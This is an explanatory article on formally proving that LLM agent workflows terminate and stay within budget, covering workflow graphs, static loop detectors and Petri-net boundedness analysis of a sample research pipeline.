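# Proving That LLM Agent Workflows Stop and Stay Within Budget

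## Agent workflows and what it means to prove a limit on them

An agent workflow is a program that connects language model calls, calls to other software, routing decisions and human approvals. Companies use these workflows to sort email, fix bugs and answer customers, but they can get stuck in loops or create new work faster than they finish it. *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a single run that led to a $47,000 bill, and *Token Budgets* (2026) catalogues 63 confirmed budget overruns. Formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves statements about every possible execution of a program, can rule out such runs before the program starts, though how much it can guarantee depends heavily on the statement to be proved.

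### The parts

On its own, a language model can only read and write text. It does so in small units called tokens, and providers usually charge by the token. The model acts on the world through a tool call, in which it writes a request in an agreed format, naming a function and its arguments, and ordinary software runs the function and returns the result. The function might search the web, edit a file or issue a refund.

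An agent is a language model in a loop. It reasons, calls a tool, reads the result, updates its record of the task and repeats the cycle until the task is complete or something stops it (Hou, Wang and colleagues, *When Agents Do Not Stop*, 2026). *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (Wei, 2026) surveyed 70 open-source agent projects and found that 42 work this way.

Who decides what happens next? In a pure agent, the model does. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) compares this to drawing the next step from a probability distribution, and gives the example of a model that has to fetch a list of web pages: it may fetch the first page twice, skip the fifth, or stop early. A `for` loop does none of that. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers, draws its main distinction at the same place. Workflows follow code paths that a developer wrote in advance, and agents direct their own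 process. A workflow can still contain agents as steps. The orchestrator is the ordinary, deterministic software around them that decides which step runs next. (Anthropic also uses the word for a model that hands out subtasks. In the example below, that job belongs to the planner.)

A workflow graph represents each step as a node and each permitted move between steps as a directed edge. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a finite set of nodes and directed edges with one entry and a set of exits, where each node has a kind, such as model call, tool, router or human. A run is one execution of the workflow. It begins with a trigger, such as a user's message or a timer, and lasts until nothing more can happen.

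### A research pipeline

Consider a workflow that writes research reports. A user sends a request. A planner, which is a model call, splits the request into three tasks and puts them in a queue. A worker, also a model, takes a task and drafts an answer. A reviewer, a third model, then reads the draft and does one of three things:

1. It accepts the draft, and the task is finished.
2. It rejects the draft, and the task returns to the queue.
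3. It decides that the task was really two questions, and replaces it with two follow-up tasks, which both join the queue.

When no tasks remain, the orchestrator assembles the accepted drafts and the run ends.

Anthropic's guide recommends both parts of this design: a central model that delegates to workers, and a second model that critiques drafts in a loop. But nothing in the description makes the pipeline stop. Each replacement removes one task and adds two, so if the reviewer keeps finding new questions, the number of tasks grows from three to four to five, without limit. If the reviewer keeps rejecting drafts, the count stays at three, but the pipeline still keeps spending money.

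### Four claims that sound alike

"The pipeline won't run away" could mean any of these:

1. Work never piles up (boundedness). Some fixed number exists that the count of waiting tasks never passes.
2. The run ends (termination). Every run stops after finitely many steps.
3. The run ends within a stated number of steps, or for a stated cost (a resource bound).
4. The run ends with the work done (soundness).

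People slide from one to another all the time, and small changes to the pipeline pull them apart.

If the reviewer can no longer replace tasks, the queue never holds more than three tasks, but the reviewer can still reject the same draft forever. The workflow is then bounded but may never terminate. The term "bounded" comes from Petri nets, diagrams in which counters move between places as steps occur. *PetriBench* (2026), a test of how well language models reason about such nets, defines a net as unbounded if some sequence of steps lets the count in at least one place grow without limit. A loop that accumulates no counters can therefore run forever in a bounded net.

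If we remove the reviewer and let the planner choose how many tasks to create, every run still terminates, but the workflow has no resource bound. The planner might list four tasks or four thousand, so no number fixed beforehand covers every run.

Next, bring back the reviewer with the power to accept or reject only, return to three tasks, and have the orchestrator drop any task after its fifth rejected draft. The run ends within fifteen attempts, where an attempt is one draft plus its review. It may also end with no report in it. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, build this difference into their definitions. A loop that uses up its attempts without passing its check ends in a state they name HALT, a loop that passes ends in DONE, and only DONE asserts anything about the work. (Fifteen attempts is not yet a sum of money, either. If nothing caps the length of a draft,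 no price follows.)

Soundness needs the most care, because its formal definition is weaker than the informal one. The term comes from workflow nets, which are Petri nets with one starting place and one final place. *Computational Complexity of Alignments* (2026) lists three conditions: the procedure reaches its end, it leaves nothing behind, and every task in it could run at some point. In the standard formulation, the first condition requires only that the run *can* always still complete. The earlier pipeline with acceptance, rejection and no limit is sound, because the reviewer could always accept next time. But it also has a run that never ends, so soundness does not guarantee that a workflow will finish.

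Limits and bounds are easy to confuse. A limit is a number declared in code or configuration, while a bound is a number proved to cap a quantity in every run. Suppose a developer sets a limit of five attempts per task but still lets the reviewer replace a task with follow-up tasks. Each follow-up task gets five new attempts, so the run can go on forever even though the orchestrator enforces the limit on every task.

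### Treating the model's answer as a free choice

Nobody can predict what the reviewer will write. So how can anyone prove anything about the pipeline?

The orchestrator converts the reviewer's text into one of three branches: accept, reject or replace. A proof considers all three branches at every review, in every order, so it doesn't need to predict what the model writes to cover the resulting run.

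Recent papers avoid assumptions about how the model works in slightly different ways. Bhardwaj and colleagues define a worker as any procedure that may change files and return a transcript, and assume nothing else about it. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) models the language model as an arbitrary oracle, a function whose inner workings the proof does not depend on. Bollig, Függer and Nowak (2026), in *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts*, treat model calls, tool calls and human inputs as opaque functions. In their semantics, a conditional stands for the executions through either branch, and a loop stands for the executions with any number of rounds, including zero, with no upper limit. They can then guarantee that no participant gets stuck waiting for a message that never comes. They do not claim that the model's answers are right or that the loop will exit.

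Liu (2026), in *$\lambda_A$*, gives about the simplest termination proof of this kind, for a small formal language for describing agents. The proof considers a loop capped at n rounds. If n is zero, the loop returns its input. If n is greater than zero, the loop runs its body once, then either stops or continues as a loop capped at n − 1 rounds, which ends by the same argument. The proof doesn't depend on the model's answers, so it holds whatever they are.

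The proof requires every model call and tool call to return, so it doesn't cover a call that hangs. Liu's count of n rounds also holds only if the body restarts the loop at most once per round. A body that restarts it twice per round, such as a reviewer that replaces one task with two, would still terminate but could take 2ⁿ − 1 rounds. With a cap of 20, that means 1,048,575 rounds instead of 20.

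Treating the oracle as a function assumes that it returns the same answer whenever it receives the same input, but real language models often don't. It is safer to assume that the oracle makes a fresh choice at every call, which covers both cases.

The list of branches has to be complete, so the graph needs an arrow for each way the reviewer can fail, such as returning gibberish, refusing, or timing out. If the orchestrator treats gibberish as a rejection, the three branches suffice. But if it crashes and another program restarts it, the graph is missing a fourth branch.

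The proof gives unlikely runs the same weight as any other, which is reasonable because a reviewer's rejections are not independent. If the reviewer rejected one draft in ten, independently each time, ten rejections in a row would happen once in ten billion tries. But if the task is impossible, the reviewer will keep rejecting drafts. Hou and colleagues also consider an outsider who crafts a document or request so that the agent keeps repeating itself. A guarantee about the average run does little to protect the person who has to pay for such a run.

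### Formal models that allow too much

A proof about a workflow applies to a formal model of it, which can differ from the real workflow. An over-approximation is a formal model that allows everything the real workflow can do, and perhaps more. Any bound that holds for every run of an over-approximation therefore also holds for every run of the real workflow.

A formal model that leaves out details of the code can produce false alarms. Suppose the pipeline's code labels the planner's three tasks "broad" and all follow-up tasks "narrow", and lets the reviewer replace only broad ones. The real queue never exceeds six tasks. But a formal model that ignores the labels allows endless splitting, so an analyst who relies on it will report a runaway that cannot happen.

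Hou and colleagues scanned 6,549 repositories for loops without an effective limit. Their tool reported 74, and manual review confirmed 68. Chen and colleagues' tool also over-approximates where it cannot resolve the code exactly, and it raised an alarm on 8% of the workflows whose bug developers had already fixed. These false-alarm rates are tolerable. However, Chen and colleagues' tool missed 16% of the real bugs in the test set. It is good at finding bugs, but the absence of an alarm does not prove that a workflow has none.

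If the formal model omits a real arrow, the bound doesn't cover any run that takes it. Xavier and colleagues require a graph extracted from code to have no missing steps, no invented steps, and an edge exactly where the workflow permits a move. For boundedness, termination and resource bounds, only omissions can invalidate a proof, because those claims concern every run and an invented arrow can only make them harder to prove. An over-approximation is not enough to prove soundness, because an invented arrow to the exit can make a stuck pipeline look as though it can still complete. Some frameworks let a program add agents or change its routes while it runs, and Xavier and colleagues warn that the guarantee may then lapse unless someone verifies the new graph.

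### What the halting problem rules out

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that termination is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether that program halts. If such an algorithm existed, someone could write a program that runs it on the program's own code and then does the opposite of what it predicts, so the prediction would be wrong. This argument does not apply to restricted models in which such a program cannot be written. If a system has only finitely many states, an algorithm can list them and look for a reachable cycle. Petri nets can have infinitely many states, but an algorithm can still decide whether every run of a given net ends.

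Turing's theorem rules out a single procedure that decides for every program whether it halts, but it does not stop anyone from proving that a particular loop with a cap of twenty rounds ends. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (2026) points to the many tools that analyse termination despite the theorem. *SoK* (2025), a survey of agent security, argues that predicting whether an agent will take some sensitive action on arbitrary input is equivalent to the halting problem, and that this makes it impossible to quantify risk in advance. The equivalence is a fair claim about an agent that writes and runs whatever code it likes without any limit, but the argument goes too far if applied to workflows in general. *Effect-Transparent Governance for AI Workflow Architectures* (2026) sensibly distinguishes checks on a workflow's structure, which always return an answer, from halting and other questions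 about what arbitrary programs do, which are undecidable.

So the more a workflow may do, the less anyone can prove about it. Wei openly accepts this trade-off in a design that has no implementation. The graph is fixed and has no cycles, and every step has a retry limit and a timeout, so every run provably ends. Wei gives up steps that expand into new steps, races between rival approaches, and any return to a finished step. The research pipeline fits this design only partly, because rejection can become a retry, but replacement creates tasks during the run, which a fixed graph forbids.

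Bhardwaj and colleagues restore the ability to re-run finished steps, but this makes their bound larger. They also point out that a decidable question may still leave the operator with nothing useful. Even if a run is certain to end, the person who has to authorise it wants to know how much work it will do before it ends, as a number computed from quantities already written down.

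## Extracting the workflow from code and finding loops without a limit

Developers usually write workflows in Python, but a proof needs the workflow's graph, so the nodes and edges have to be extracted from the code. If the extracted graph is missing an edge, the proof does not apply to the workflow that actually runs.

Model checkers, the established tools for verifying systems with finitely many states, require a developer to write the graph out by hand. For an email workflow with eight nodes, Xavier and colleagues needed about 60 lines in the input language of SPIN, one such tool. That much work is tolerable once, but much less so every time somebody edits the workflow. Three groups therefore built static analysers, which examine a program without running it, to extract the graph automatically. Xavier and colleagues built Agentproof, Hou and colleagues built IAL-Scan, and Chen and colleagues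 built Apsis.

### Getting the graph out of a framework

Most of these workflows are built on a framework, a library that supplies the orchestrator and lets developers describe the steps in its own vocabulary. Different frameworks' vocabularies have little in common.

| Framework | What the developer writes | Where the edges come from |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Named nodes, and edges between them | Mostly explicit; a conditional edge carries a list of possible targets |
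| CrewAI | A list of tasks, run in sequence or under a manager | The order of the list or the manager's routing, plus declared dependencies |
| AutoGen | A team of agents that take turns in a group chat | The speaking order; the extractor adds an entry and an exit |
| Google ADK | Agents nested in sequential, parallel and loop containers | The nesting, which the extractor flattens |

Agentproof converts all four into the same kind of graph. Some of the conversion is guesswork. For example, it identifies human approval steps in LangGraph by looking for "human" in the step's name, and it treats an approval step with any other name as a model call. Xavier and colleagues tested the extractors on 27 small cases, and the extractors recovered every node and edge. The cases used stubs, simple stand-ins for real framework objects, so the result shows that the extractors handle the patterns their developers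 anticipated. Nobody knows yet how well they work on messy production code.

Agentproof and Apsis start from the workflow object that the framework has built, while IAL-Scan parses the source files. The object shows how the steps are connected when the framework runs them, but it doesn't show what happens inside a step. The source files do, but a tool that parses them has to work out what every name refers to.

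The wiring also omits information needed to find many bugs. Chen and colleagues collected 861 issue reports from 13 frameworks and classified 783 of them as bugs in workflow logic. Only about a quarter were visible in the topology, the pattern of nodes and edges. The rest depended on how the steps behave. For example, two parallel steps may write to the same variable so that one result is lost, or a step may wait for an input that no other step supplies. Apsis therefore adds labels to the graph that record which inputs are mandatory, how a shared variable merges simultaneous writes, and what each step's role permits.

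The taxonomy from those reports has six categories: workflows that stall or run away, mismatched data between steps, routes to the wrong step, corrupted shared state, nested workflows with missing inputs, and steps that exceed their role or ask for approval at the wrong moment. Stalls and runaways matter most for termination. Apsis catches 81% of those bugs in its benchmark with the labels and 24% without them.

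### Loops that nobody wrote as loops

Searching the code for `while` and `for` does not find every loop. In LangGraph, an ordinary tool-calling agent is two nodes and a conditional edge. It repeats for as long as the model keeps returning tool calls, but the developer's code contains no loop statement.

Other loops are harder to see in the code. A LangGraph step can return the name of the next step, so the edge between them does not appear in any edge declaration. One agent can hand the conversation to another, which can hand it back. In the OpenAI Agents SDK, a developer can register an agent as a tool, and two agents registered as each other's tools can keep calling each other. An error handler that sends execution back to the model call also creates a loop.

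Some loops do use an ordinary `while`, but inside a single step of the workflow graph, so a tool that reads only the graph would find one step and no cycle. Hou and colleagues found one in the project bisheng, inside a wrapper that the rest of the program treats as a plain language model. The wrapper calls the real model, and if the reply asks for a web search, it appends the reply to the message history and calls the model again. The code contains a `break`, but it only exits the inner loop over the tool requests in one reply. They found another in an NVIDIA sample assistant. When the model returns nothing usable, the code adds a message demanding a real output and tries again, under `while True`.

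General-purpose tools do badly here. Chen and colleagues ran the frameworks' own validators on 135 buggy workflows and caught none. CodeQL, GitHub's engine for querying source code, caught 7%, and 17% after the researchers extended it to read exported graphs. Language models asked to judge the workflows directly caught 77% to 88%, but also flagged about half to two-thirds of the corrected versions.

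IAL-Scan gets further because it contains a description of how eight frameworks pass control around. It reads a tool registration or a handoff as an edge, in the same way as an ordinary function call. This is how its 68 confirmed failures, spread over 47 projects, break down:

| How the loop arises | Failures | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Retry after an error or a failed check | 17 | 10 |
| Model keeps requesting tools | 16 | 11 |
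| Group chat with no limit on turns | 14 | 13 |
| Cycle in the workflow graph | 9 | 8 |
| Messages that re-enter the agent | 7 | 2 |
| Nested runs, delegation or evaluator feedback | 5 | 4 |

In 19 of the 68, the message history or other state also grows as the loop runs. Where the loop sends that history back to the model, each round costs more than the one before.

### Is there a way out?

Chen and colleagues explain Apsis with a small research workflow in LangGraph. A step named `research` passes control to `analyze`, which passes it to `verify`, which passes it back to `analyze`. No edge leads to the end. LangGraph compiles this without complaint. (LangGraph's own recursion limit, if it is in force, would eventually halt the program with an error.)

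Apsis first turns the code into a list of steps and edges. It then computes the strongly connected components, which are the largest groups of steps in which every step can reach every other. `analyze` and `verify` form such a group. `research` is not part of it because no path leads back to `research`. A run that leaves a component can never return to it, so in a finite graph an endless run must eventually stay inside one component. Apsis therefore checks whether each component that contains a cycle has a valid exit. It finds none for the component containing `analyze` and `verify`, and reports the loop.

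Agentproof would catch the same defect with a different method. It searches forwards from the entry to find every step that a run can reach, then backwards from the exits to find every step that can reach an exit. A step found only by the forward search is a trap, and here all three steps are traps. The forward search also checks that every exit is reachable from the entry. Four simpler checks look for steps with no outgoing edge, routers with unconditional edges, tool steps that declare no tools, and workflows with no human step. All six checks together take about a tenth of a second on a graph of 5,000 nodes.

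The evidence for Agentproof is limited. Xavier and colleagues ran it on 18 workflows they had written, each with 5 to 12 nodes, and it found structural defects in five. One of the five was a brainstorming session in which the agents take turns forever. Xavier and colleagues had planted the defects, so the test confirms that the checks work but does not show how common such defects are.

Most developers would repair the loop by adding a second edge out of `verify`, which leads to the end when `verify` approves the analysis. Every step can then reach the exit and both searches pass, but this leaves open whether the workflow stops.

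The workflow might stop, but `verify` can also keep rejecting the analysis until the money runs out. Xavier and colleagues prove that if the backward search passes, every reachable step has a path to some exit, but a run doesn't have to take that path. They also prove a lemma in their appendix that, without dead ends, every maximal trace finishes at an exit. This doesn't rule out a workflow that runs forever, because they define a trace as a *finite* sequence of steps.

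Apsis has a similar problem, and a misleading name makes it worse. Its rule for runaway loops relies on a condition called `bounded`, which holds when the cycle has a valid exit, whether or not the loop is guaranteed to reach it. Chen and colleagues do write elsewhere that a loop whose exit depends on the model needs an explicit limit, and one of the bugs they reported to maintainers is a step that repeats until the model sets a flag. Still, someone who receives a clean report from Apsis should assume only that the loops can stop.

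Hou and colleagues list a missing exit as a cause in only 23 of their 68 confirmed failures. The other 45 apparently had an exit, but they had no limit that would force a run to take it.

### How good is the $47,000 story?

Chen and colleagues present the analyse-verify loop as the source code of the $47,000 incident. Their only cited source is a blog post, Anhaia's *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself*, which retells the story second-hand and ends by recommending a book on AI agents. Okodi, a developer of monitoring software, also retells it in *The AI Agent That Cost $47,000 While Everyone Thought It Was Working* and names the engineer Teja Kusireddy as the person who first made the incident public. ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) summarises the original account and warns that the account also promotes a product of GetOnStack,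 the company involved.

The reported total also doesn't add up as an API bill alone. The weekly costs of $127, $891, $6,240 and $18,400 sum to $25,658, and Okodi attributes the rest to infrastructure and computing costs that the original account didn't itemize. The $50 that Chen and colleagues say the run should have stayed under is a spending cap Anhaia suggests in hindsight, not an estimate of what the work should have cost.

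Okodi says that the original describes four agents without naming them, and that the roles in the retelling are plausible inventions. The LangGraph program is therefore an illustration. Two agents probably did get stuck asking each other for clarification and run up a large bill, but they did so by sending messages. Anhaia describes each agent reaching the other through a tool call, with no orchestrator in charge. That loop is much harder to extract than one made of three declared edges, so finding the loop in the LangGraph program is weak evidence that Apsis would have caught the real one.

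### Does a limit cover the whole loop?

IAL-Scan also begins with strongly connected components. It drops those that a run cannot reach, those that neither make a costly call nor add to stored state, and familiar harmless cycles, such as code that fetches one page of results after another. For each remaining loop, it identifies what determines whether the loop repeats: a fixed condition in the code, the model's output, a tool's result, an exception or something outside the program. The loop must have a limit that applies to the path that repeats, and an exit that depends on the model's output does not count.

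Hou and colleagues call this bound coverage, although the coverage comes from a limit rather than a proved bound. Their standard example of a failure is a limit in the wrong place. Suppose `analyze` is an agent that may take at most ten turns. Each time `verify` rejects its result, `analyze` starts again with ten more turns. If `verify` keeps rejecting the results, the run never ends, even though every call stays within its limit. Someone who searches the code for `max_turns` will find the limit and may wrongly conclude that the whole run is bounded.

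The two questions come apart as the loop changes:

| Version of the loop | Can every step reach an exit? | Does a limit cover the cycle? | Does every run end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `verify` always returns to `analyze` | No | No | No |
| `verify` may approve and exit | Yes | No | No |
| As above, with ten turns at most inside each call to `analyze` | Yes | No | No |
| As above, and the orchestrator forces an exit after five rounds | Yes | Yes | Yes, if every call returns |

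A loop can have a limit that never takes effect. Chen and colleagues found examples in live projects. One program counted a sub-agent's failures but reset the counter each time it wrapped the sub-agent again, so the count never reached the cap. Another had its check on the number of steps in code that never ran. Verifying a limit means confirming that every trip round the loop increases the counter, that nothing resets it during the run, and that reaching the limit forces an exit.

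A component can also contain more than one cycle. If `verify` can send hopeless analyses back to `research` as well as to `analyze`, both cycles lie in the same component, but a limit on returns to `analyze` doesn't limit returns to `research`. IAL-Scan selects only one controlling condition per component, so it may report that both loops are covered when only one is.

A stricter test is easy to state. Delete from the graph every edge that has a working limit, and look for a cycle in what remains. If there is none, an endless run would have to cross some limited edge infinitely often, and the limit forbids that. So every run ends, provided that each step does. (Turning this argument into a measure that falls with every step gives a ranking function.)

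Agentproof's policy language comes close to a test of this kind. It can express the rule that once one event occurs, another must follow within *k* steps, and it can check the rule against every path in the graph, which would establish a real bound. But the extracted graph contains no counters, so it includes paths that go round the loop a thousand times even when the code allows five. The rule therefore fails on both the bottom row of the table and the row above. Proving a bound on a loop that stops because of a limit requires a model that includes the limit.

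### What the tools miss

A report of no unlimited loops is less reliable than the accuracy figures suggest. IAL-Scan's static analysis produced 340 candidates in 264 projects. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then read an excerpt of the code around each ambiguous candidate and could discard candidates but not add any. That left 74 reports, including the 68 confirmed failures. A cautious user can tolerate the other six, which were false alarms. Each was a real loop with a working limit, but the tool had failed to connect the two.

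A bigger worry is that the model discards some real failures. Hou and colleagues ran the whole analysis three times. The static part gave the same 340 candidates every time, but the model kept 68 of the confirmed failures in one run, 64 in another and 60 in the last. Three other models kept 54, 47 and 41. This is a nuisance in a bug finder, but it rules out using the model's filtering in a proof, because any loop it discards could be a real failure. A guarantee would require reviewing all 340 candidates without the model.

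The same instability weakens part of the ablation, the experiment in which Hou and colleagues removed one component of the tool at a time. Without the description of the frameworks, false alarms rose from 6 to 215, far too large an increase to be noise. But the number of confirmed failures fell to between 60 and 62 whichever static component they removed, and the complete tool also found only 60 in one of its runs. So the experiment shows that the components reduce false alarms or cost, but not that they help find more failures.

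The share of real loops that IAL-Scan finds is unknown. Hou and colleagues compared it with two systems built on language models and found seven failures that only those systems had reported. IAL-Scan found 68 of the resulting 75 failures, or 91%, but this figure can't be taken as its overall detection rate because the comparison covered only the 264 projects where IAL-Scan already had a candidate and left out the other 6,285. The other two systems also ran under tight limits. One hit its time or error limit in 75 projects, and the other read little more than a third of the Python files.

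Apsis has a measured recall of 84% on its 135 benchmark bugs, and 91% of its alarms were correct. Chen and colleagues included a bug in the benchmark only if it left a trace in the static graph, could be reproduced from a small example and had a fix that the maintainers accepted. Those conditions favour bugs that a static tool can find. Apsis also found 36 new bugs in 21 live repositories, and maintainers have fixed 33 of them. This is good evidence that Apsis is useful, but it doesn't show how many bugs the tool missed.

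Tools cannot determine some edges from the code because the program computes their destinations at runtime. IAL-Scan records such a destination as unresolved and draws no precise edge, so the extracted graph can omit a cycle that passes through it. Apsis includes every possible target when the code lists them, and otherwise assumes that the edge is unsafe. This policy is better, but if it adds a false edge out of a loop, a rule that looks for loops without an exit will miss that loop.

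Another weakness is that IAL-Scan treats a loop as bounded if it has a framework's default limit or a limit that depends on configuration. The verdict then holds only while the deployed settings match those assumed in the analysis. Workflows that rewrite their own graph during a run are a bigger problem, and Xavier and colleagues leave automatic re-verification after each change to future work.

Even a perfectly extracted graph shows where work can go next but not how much work is waiting there. In the research pipeline, the reviewer can replace a task with two follow-up tasks. The graph shows this as an edge from the reviewer back to the queue, the same edge it would show if the reviewer put back only one task.

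## Modelling the workflow as a Petri net and testing whether work piles up

A Petri net's state is a count of the work waiting at each point in the workflow, and the numbers on its arrows show how much work each step adds. An algorithm can use these numbers to decide whether work can pile up without limit, and can often produce evidence short enough to check by hand.

### Places, transitions and marks

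A Petri net has two kinds of node: places, which hold counters called marks, and transitions, which change how many marks each place holds. Most of the literature calls these counters tokens, but Gu and Zhu (2026), in *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI*, call them marks because "token" already has another meaning for language models.

Each arrow joins a place to a transition or a transition to a place, and has a whole number, usually 1. A transition can fire when every place with an arrow to that transition holds at least as many marks as the arrow's number. Firing removes those marks and adds new ones to the places that the transition's outgoing arrows lead to. The marking, which lists the count in every place, is the net's entire state. If several transitions can fire, any of them may go next, so a proof about the net covers every order of events and every answer the model might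 give.

Most parts of a workflow translate directly:

| In the workflow | In the net |
|---|---|
| A queue or inbox | A place with one mark per waiting item |
| A human approval | A place that gains a mark when the person approves and loses it when the approved action happens |
| A lock, or a free worker | A place with one mark, which a transition takes and a later one returns |
| A budget | A place with one mark per unit, which transitions take and never return |
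| A model call or tool call | A transition |
| A routing decision | One transition per outcome, all taking a mark from the same place |

Gu and Zhu use this translation for an agent that releases software. They want deployments never to outnumber approvals. In the net, the deploy transition takes a mark from the place for unused approvals, so it can't fire if that place is empty. HASH's company blog post *Petri Net-Powered Agents* describes a similar mapping, with the agent's plan as the net and its current state as the marking.

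### The research pipeline as a net

The research pipeline needs four places: `request`, `task`, `draft` and `done`. A run starts with one mark in `request`. The incidence matrix C has a row for each place and a column for each transition. Each entry is the number of marks the transition adds to the place minus the number it removes.

| | plan | work | accept | reject | replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
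| `request` | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `task` | +3 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
| `draft` | 0 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| `done` | 0 | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0 |

The +1 and +2 in the `task` row are what the workflow graph left out.

The state equation gives the current marking as M = M₀ + C·y, where M₀ is the starting marking and y lists how often each transition has fired. Suppose the planner has run once and the worker twice, and the reviewer has accepted one draft and rejected the other. Then `task` holds 3 − 2 + 1 = 2 marks, `done` holds one, and the other places are empty.

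The state equation ignores the order of events, so some of its solutions are impossible. If the worker and `replace` each fire once and the planner never fires, the equation gives a marking with the request still waiting and one task in the queue. No run reaches this marking, because the worker would have to take a task from an empty queue. Every marking that a run can reach does satisfy the equation, which makes it an over-approximation, so any upper limit derived from it also holds for the real net.

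The entry +3 assumes that the planner always creates three tasks. If the model chooses the number, the usual approach is to use a transition that adds one task and can fire repeatedly, because a single transition always adds the same number of marks. The net then has runs in which planning never finishes, although a real planner always returns a finite list. It is simpler to have the orchestrator reject any list longer than, say, ten tasks. The analyst can then model the planner as always creating ten, since extra tasks can't prevent anything that a shorter list would allow.

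### When the reviewer can only accept or reject

Without `replace`, a weighted sum settles the matter:

3 · `request` + `task` + `draft` + `done`

The sum starts at 3. Planning removes one mark worth 3 and adds three marks worth 1 each. Every other transition swaps one mark worth 1 for another. The sum therefore stays at 3 in every run, and no place can hold more than three marks.

A place invariant is a list of weights x, one per place, with x·C = 0, which means that no transition changes the weighted sum of tokens x·M. By the state equation, this sum equals x·M₀ for every marking M that a run can reach. If all the weights are positive, each place can hold at most x·M₀ divided by its weight.

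The pipeline can still run forever. After planning, the marking is (0, 3, 0, 0), with the places in the same order as in the table. If the worker drafts an answer and the reviewer rejects it, the marking returns to (0, 3, 0, 0), and this can repeat indefinitely. Work never piles up, but each round uses two model calls.

Adding a place named `calls` that gains a mark at every draft and every review makes the cost visible. The net is then unbounded, because each rejected draft leaves `calls` two higher and everything else unchanged. Whether the net is bounded therefore depends on what the modeller chose to count. Anyone reviewing such a proof should look for places that represent money, messages and stored history. Some of the loops that Hou and colleagues confirmed accumulate such state, and a net without a place for it would look stable.

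### From three tasks to four

With `replace` back in the net, two steps are enough to show the problem:

(0, 3, 0, 0) → work → (0, 2, 1, 0) → replace → (0, 4, 0, 0)

The queue has grown from three tasks to four and nothing else has changed, so the same two steps can happen again, giving five tasks, then six. This follows from the monotonicity lemma in Esparza's lecture notes *Petri Nets* (2019), which says that any sequence that can fire from one marking can also fire from a larger one, because extra marks never block a transition.

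Esparza proves that every unbounded net has a growing pair like this one. Some run reaches a marking and later another with at least as many marks in every place and more in at least one. The proof starts from the fact that an unbounded net has an infinite run that never repeats a marking. By Dickson's lemma, some marking in that run is followed later by another at least as large in every place. Because the two markings differ, the later one must be larger in at least one place.

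This gives an algorithm that always finishes. It explores markings outwards from the initial one and compares each new marking with those that led to it. The net is unbounded if the algorithm finds a growing pair, and bounded if it runs out of new markings first.

Richard Karp and Raymond Miller's construction, from 1969, also identifies which places can grow. Whenever a new marking is larger than one that led to it, the construction replaces each count that grew with the symbol ω, which stands for "as many as you like". Adding to ω or subtracting from it leaves ω. One branch for the pipeline goes like this:

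| Step | Marking reached | Recorded as |
|---|---|---|
| start | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| plan | (0, 3, 0, 0) | (0, 3, 0, 0) |
| work | (0, 2, 1, 0) | (0, 2, 1, 0) |
| replace | (0, 4, 0, 0) | (0, ω, 0, 0) |
| work | (0, ω, 1, 0) | (0, ω, ω, 0) |
| accept | (0, ω, ω, 1) | (0, ω, ω, ω) |

From the last marking, every transition that can fire leads back to the same marking, so the branch ends. The construction has marked the queue, `draft` and `done` as unbounded.

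`draft` is unbounded because the net lets any number of workers write at the same time, which may not be true of the real pipeline. If only one draft can exist at a time, the net needs a place named `free` that starts with one mark, which the worker takes and every verdict returns. Then `free` + `draft` always equals 1, so there is never more than one draft, but the queue still grows.

### Finding a bound without exploring the net

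A weighted sum of tokens gives a bound as long as it never rises, even if it sometimes falls. The sum never rises if the weights x, all at least 1, satisfy x·C ≤ 0, which means that no transition adds more weight than it removes. Finding such weights is a linear program, a set of linear inequalities that standard software solves in polynomial time. If they exist, the net is bounded from any starting marking, a property called structural boundedness.

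No such weights exist for the pipeline with `replace`. Let t be the weight of a task and d the weight of a draft. The worker turns a task into a draft, so d ≤ t. `replace` turns a draft into two tasks, so 2t ≤ d. Together these give 2t ≤ t, which is impossible for positive t.

One repair is to add a place named `splits` with k marks and have `replace` take one each time it runs. If `splits` has weight 1, `replace` removes a draft and a split, with a total weight of 2, and adds two tasks with the same total weight. The weighted sum therefore stays at 3 + k for the whole run. With three splits, the queue can never hold more than six tasks.

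A net can fail this test and still be bounded from its actual starting marking. Suppose a configuration setting turns splitting on, and the net represents that setting as a place. When `replace` fires, it takes a mark from the place and immediately puts it back, so the matrix entry is 0 and the linear program still has no solution. But if the setting is off, the place is empty and `replace` never fires. Karp and Miller's construction starts from the actual marking, so it gives the right answer.

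Both answers come with evidence that is easy to check. A reviewer can check a proof of boundedness by multiplying the weights by each column of the matrix, without trusting the program that found the weights. To check a finding of unboundedness, the reviewer replays the steps and compares two markings. A claim about whether a net is bounded should come with either the weights or the steps.

### Labels, empty queues and cancelled work

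In a coloured Petri net, marks carry data. They could carry the "broad" and "narrow" labels from the earlier false alarm, so that only broad tasks can be split. If the data can take only finitely many values, an analyst can unfold the net into an ordinary one by giving each value its own place. If `request` then has weight 6, broad tasks and drafts have weight 2, and everything else has weight 1, no transition raises the weighted sum of the marks, which starts at 6. The queue therefore never holds more than six tasks, which removes the false alarm.

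Gu and Zhu point out that unfolding a coloured net can make it exponentially larger, and that the unfolded net's set of reachable markings can be exponentially larger again. Twenty tasks, each queued, drafted or done, have 231 possible markings if the marks are interchangeable, but 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, if each task has its own name. A model should therefore leave out names unless the routing depends on them.

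Some data, such as the text of a draft, can take infinitely many values. If marks can carry arbitrary text or numbers and transitions can compute with them, the net can simulate any program, so by the halting problem no algorithm can decide for every such net whether it stops. Gu and Zhu give the standard remedy, which is to represent an email in the net only by its class. The model must then allow every route that an email of that class might take.

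The step that assembles the report runs when no tasks remain, but ordinary transitions can test only whether a mark is present, not whether a place is empty. An inhibitor arc adds that test, but the net is then no longer monotonic, because an extra mark can prevent a transition from firing. In the 1960s Marvin Minsky showed that a machine with two counters it can test for zero can simulate any computer. Boundedness and termination are therefore undecidable for nets that can test two or more places for emptiness.

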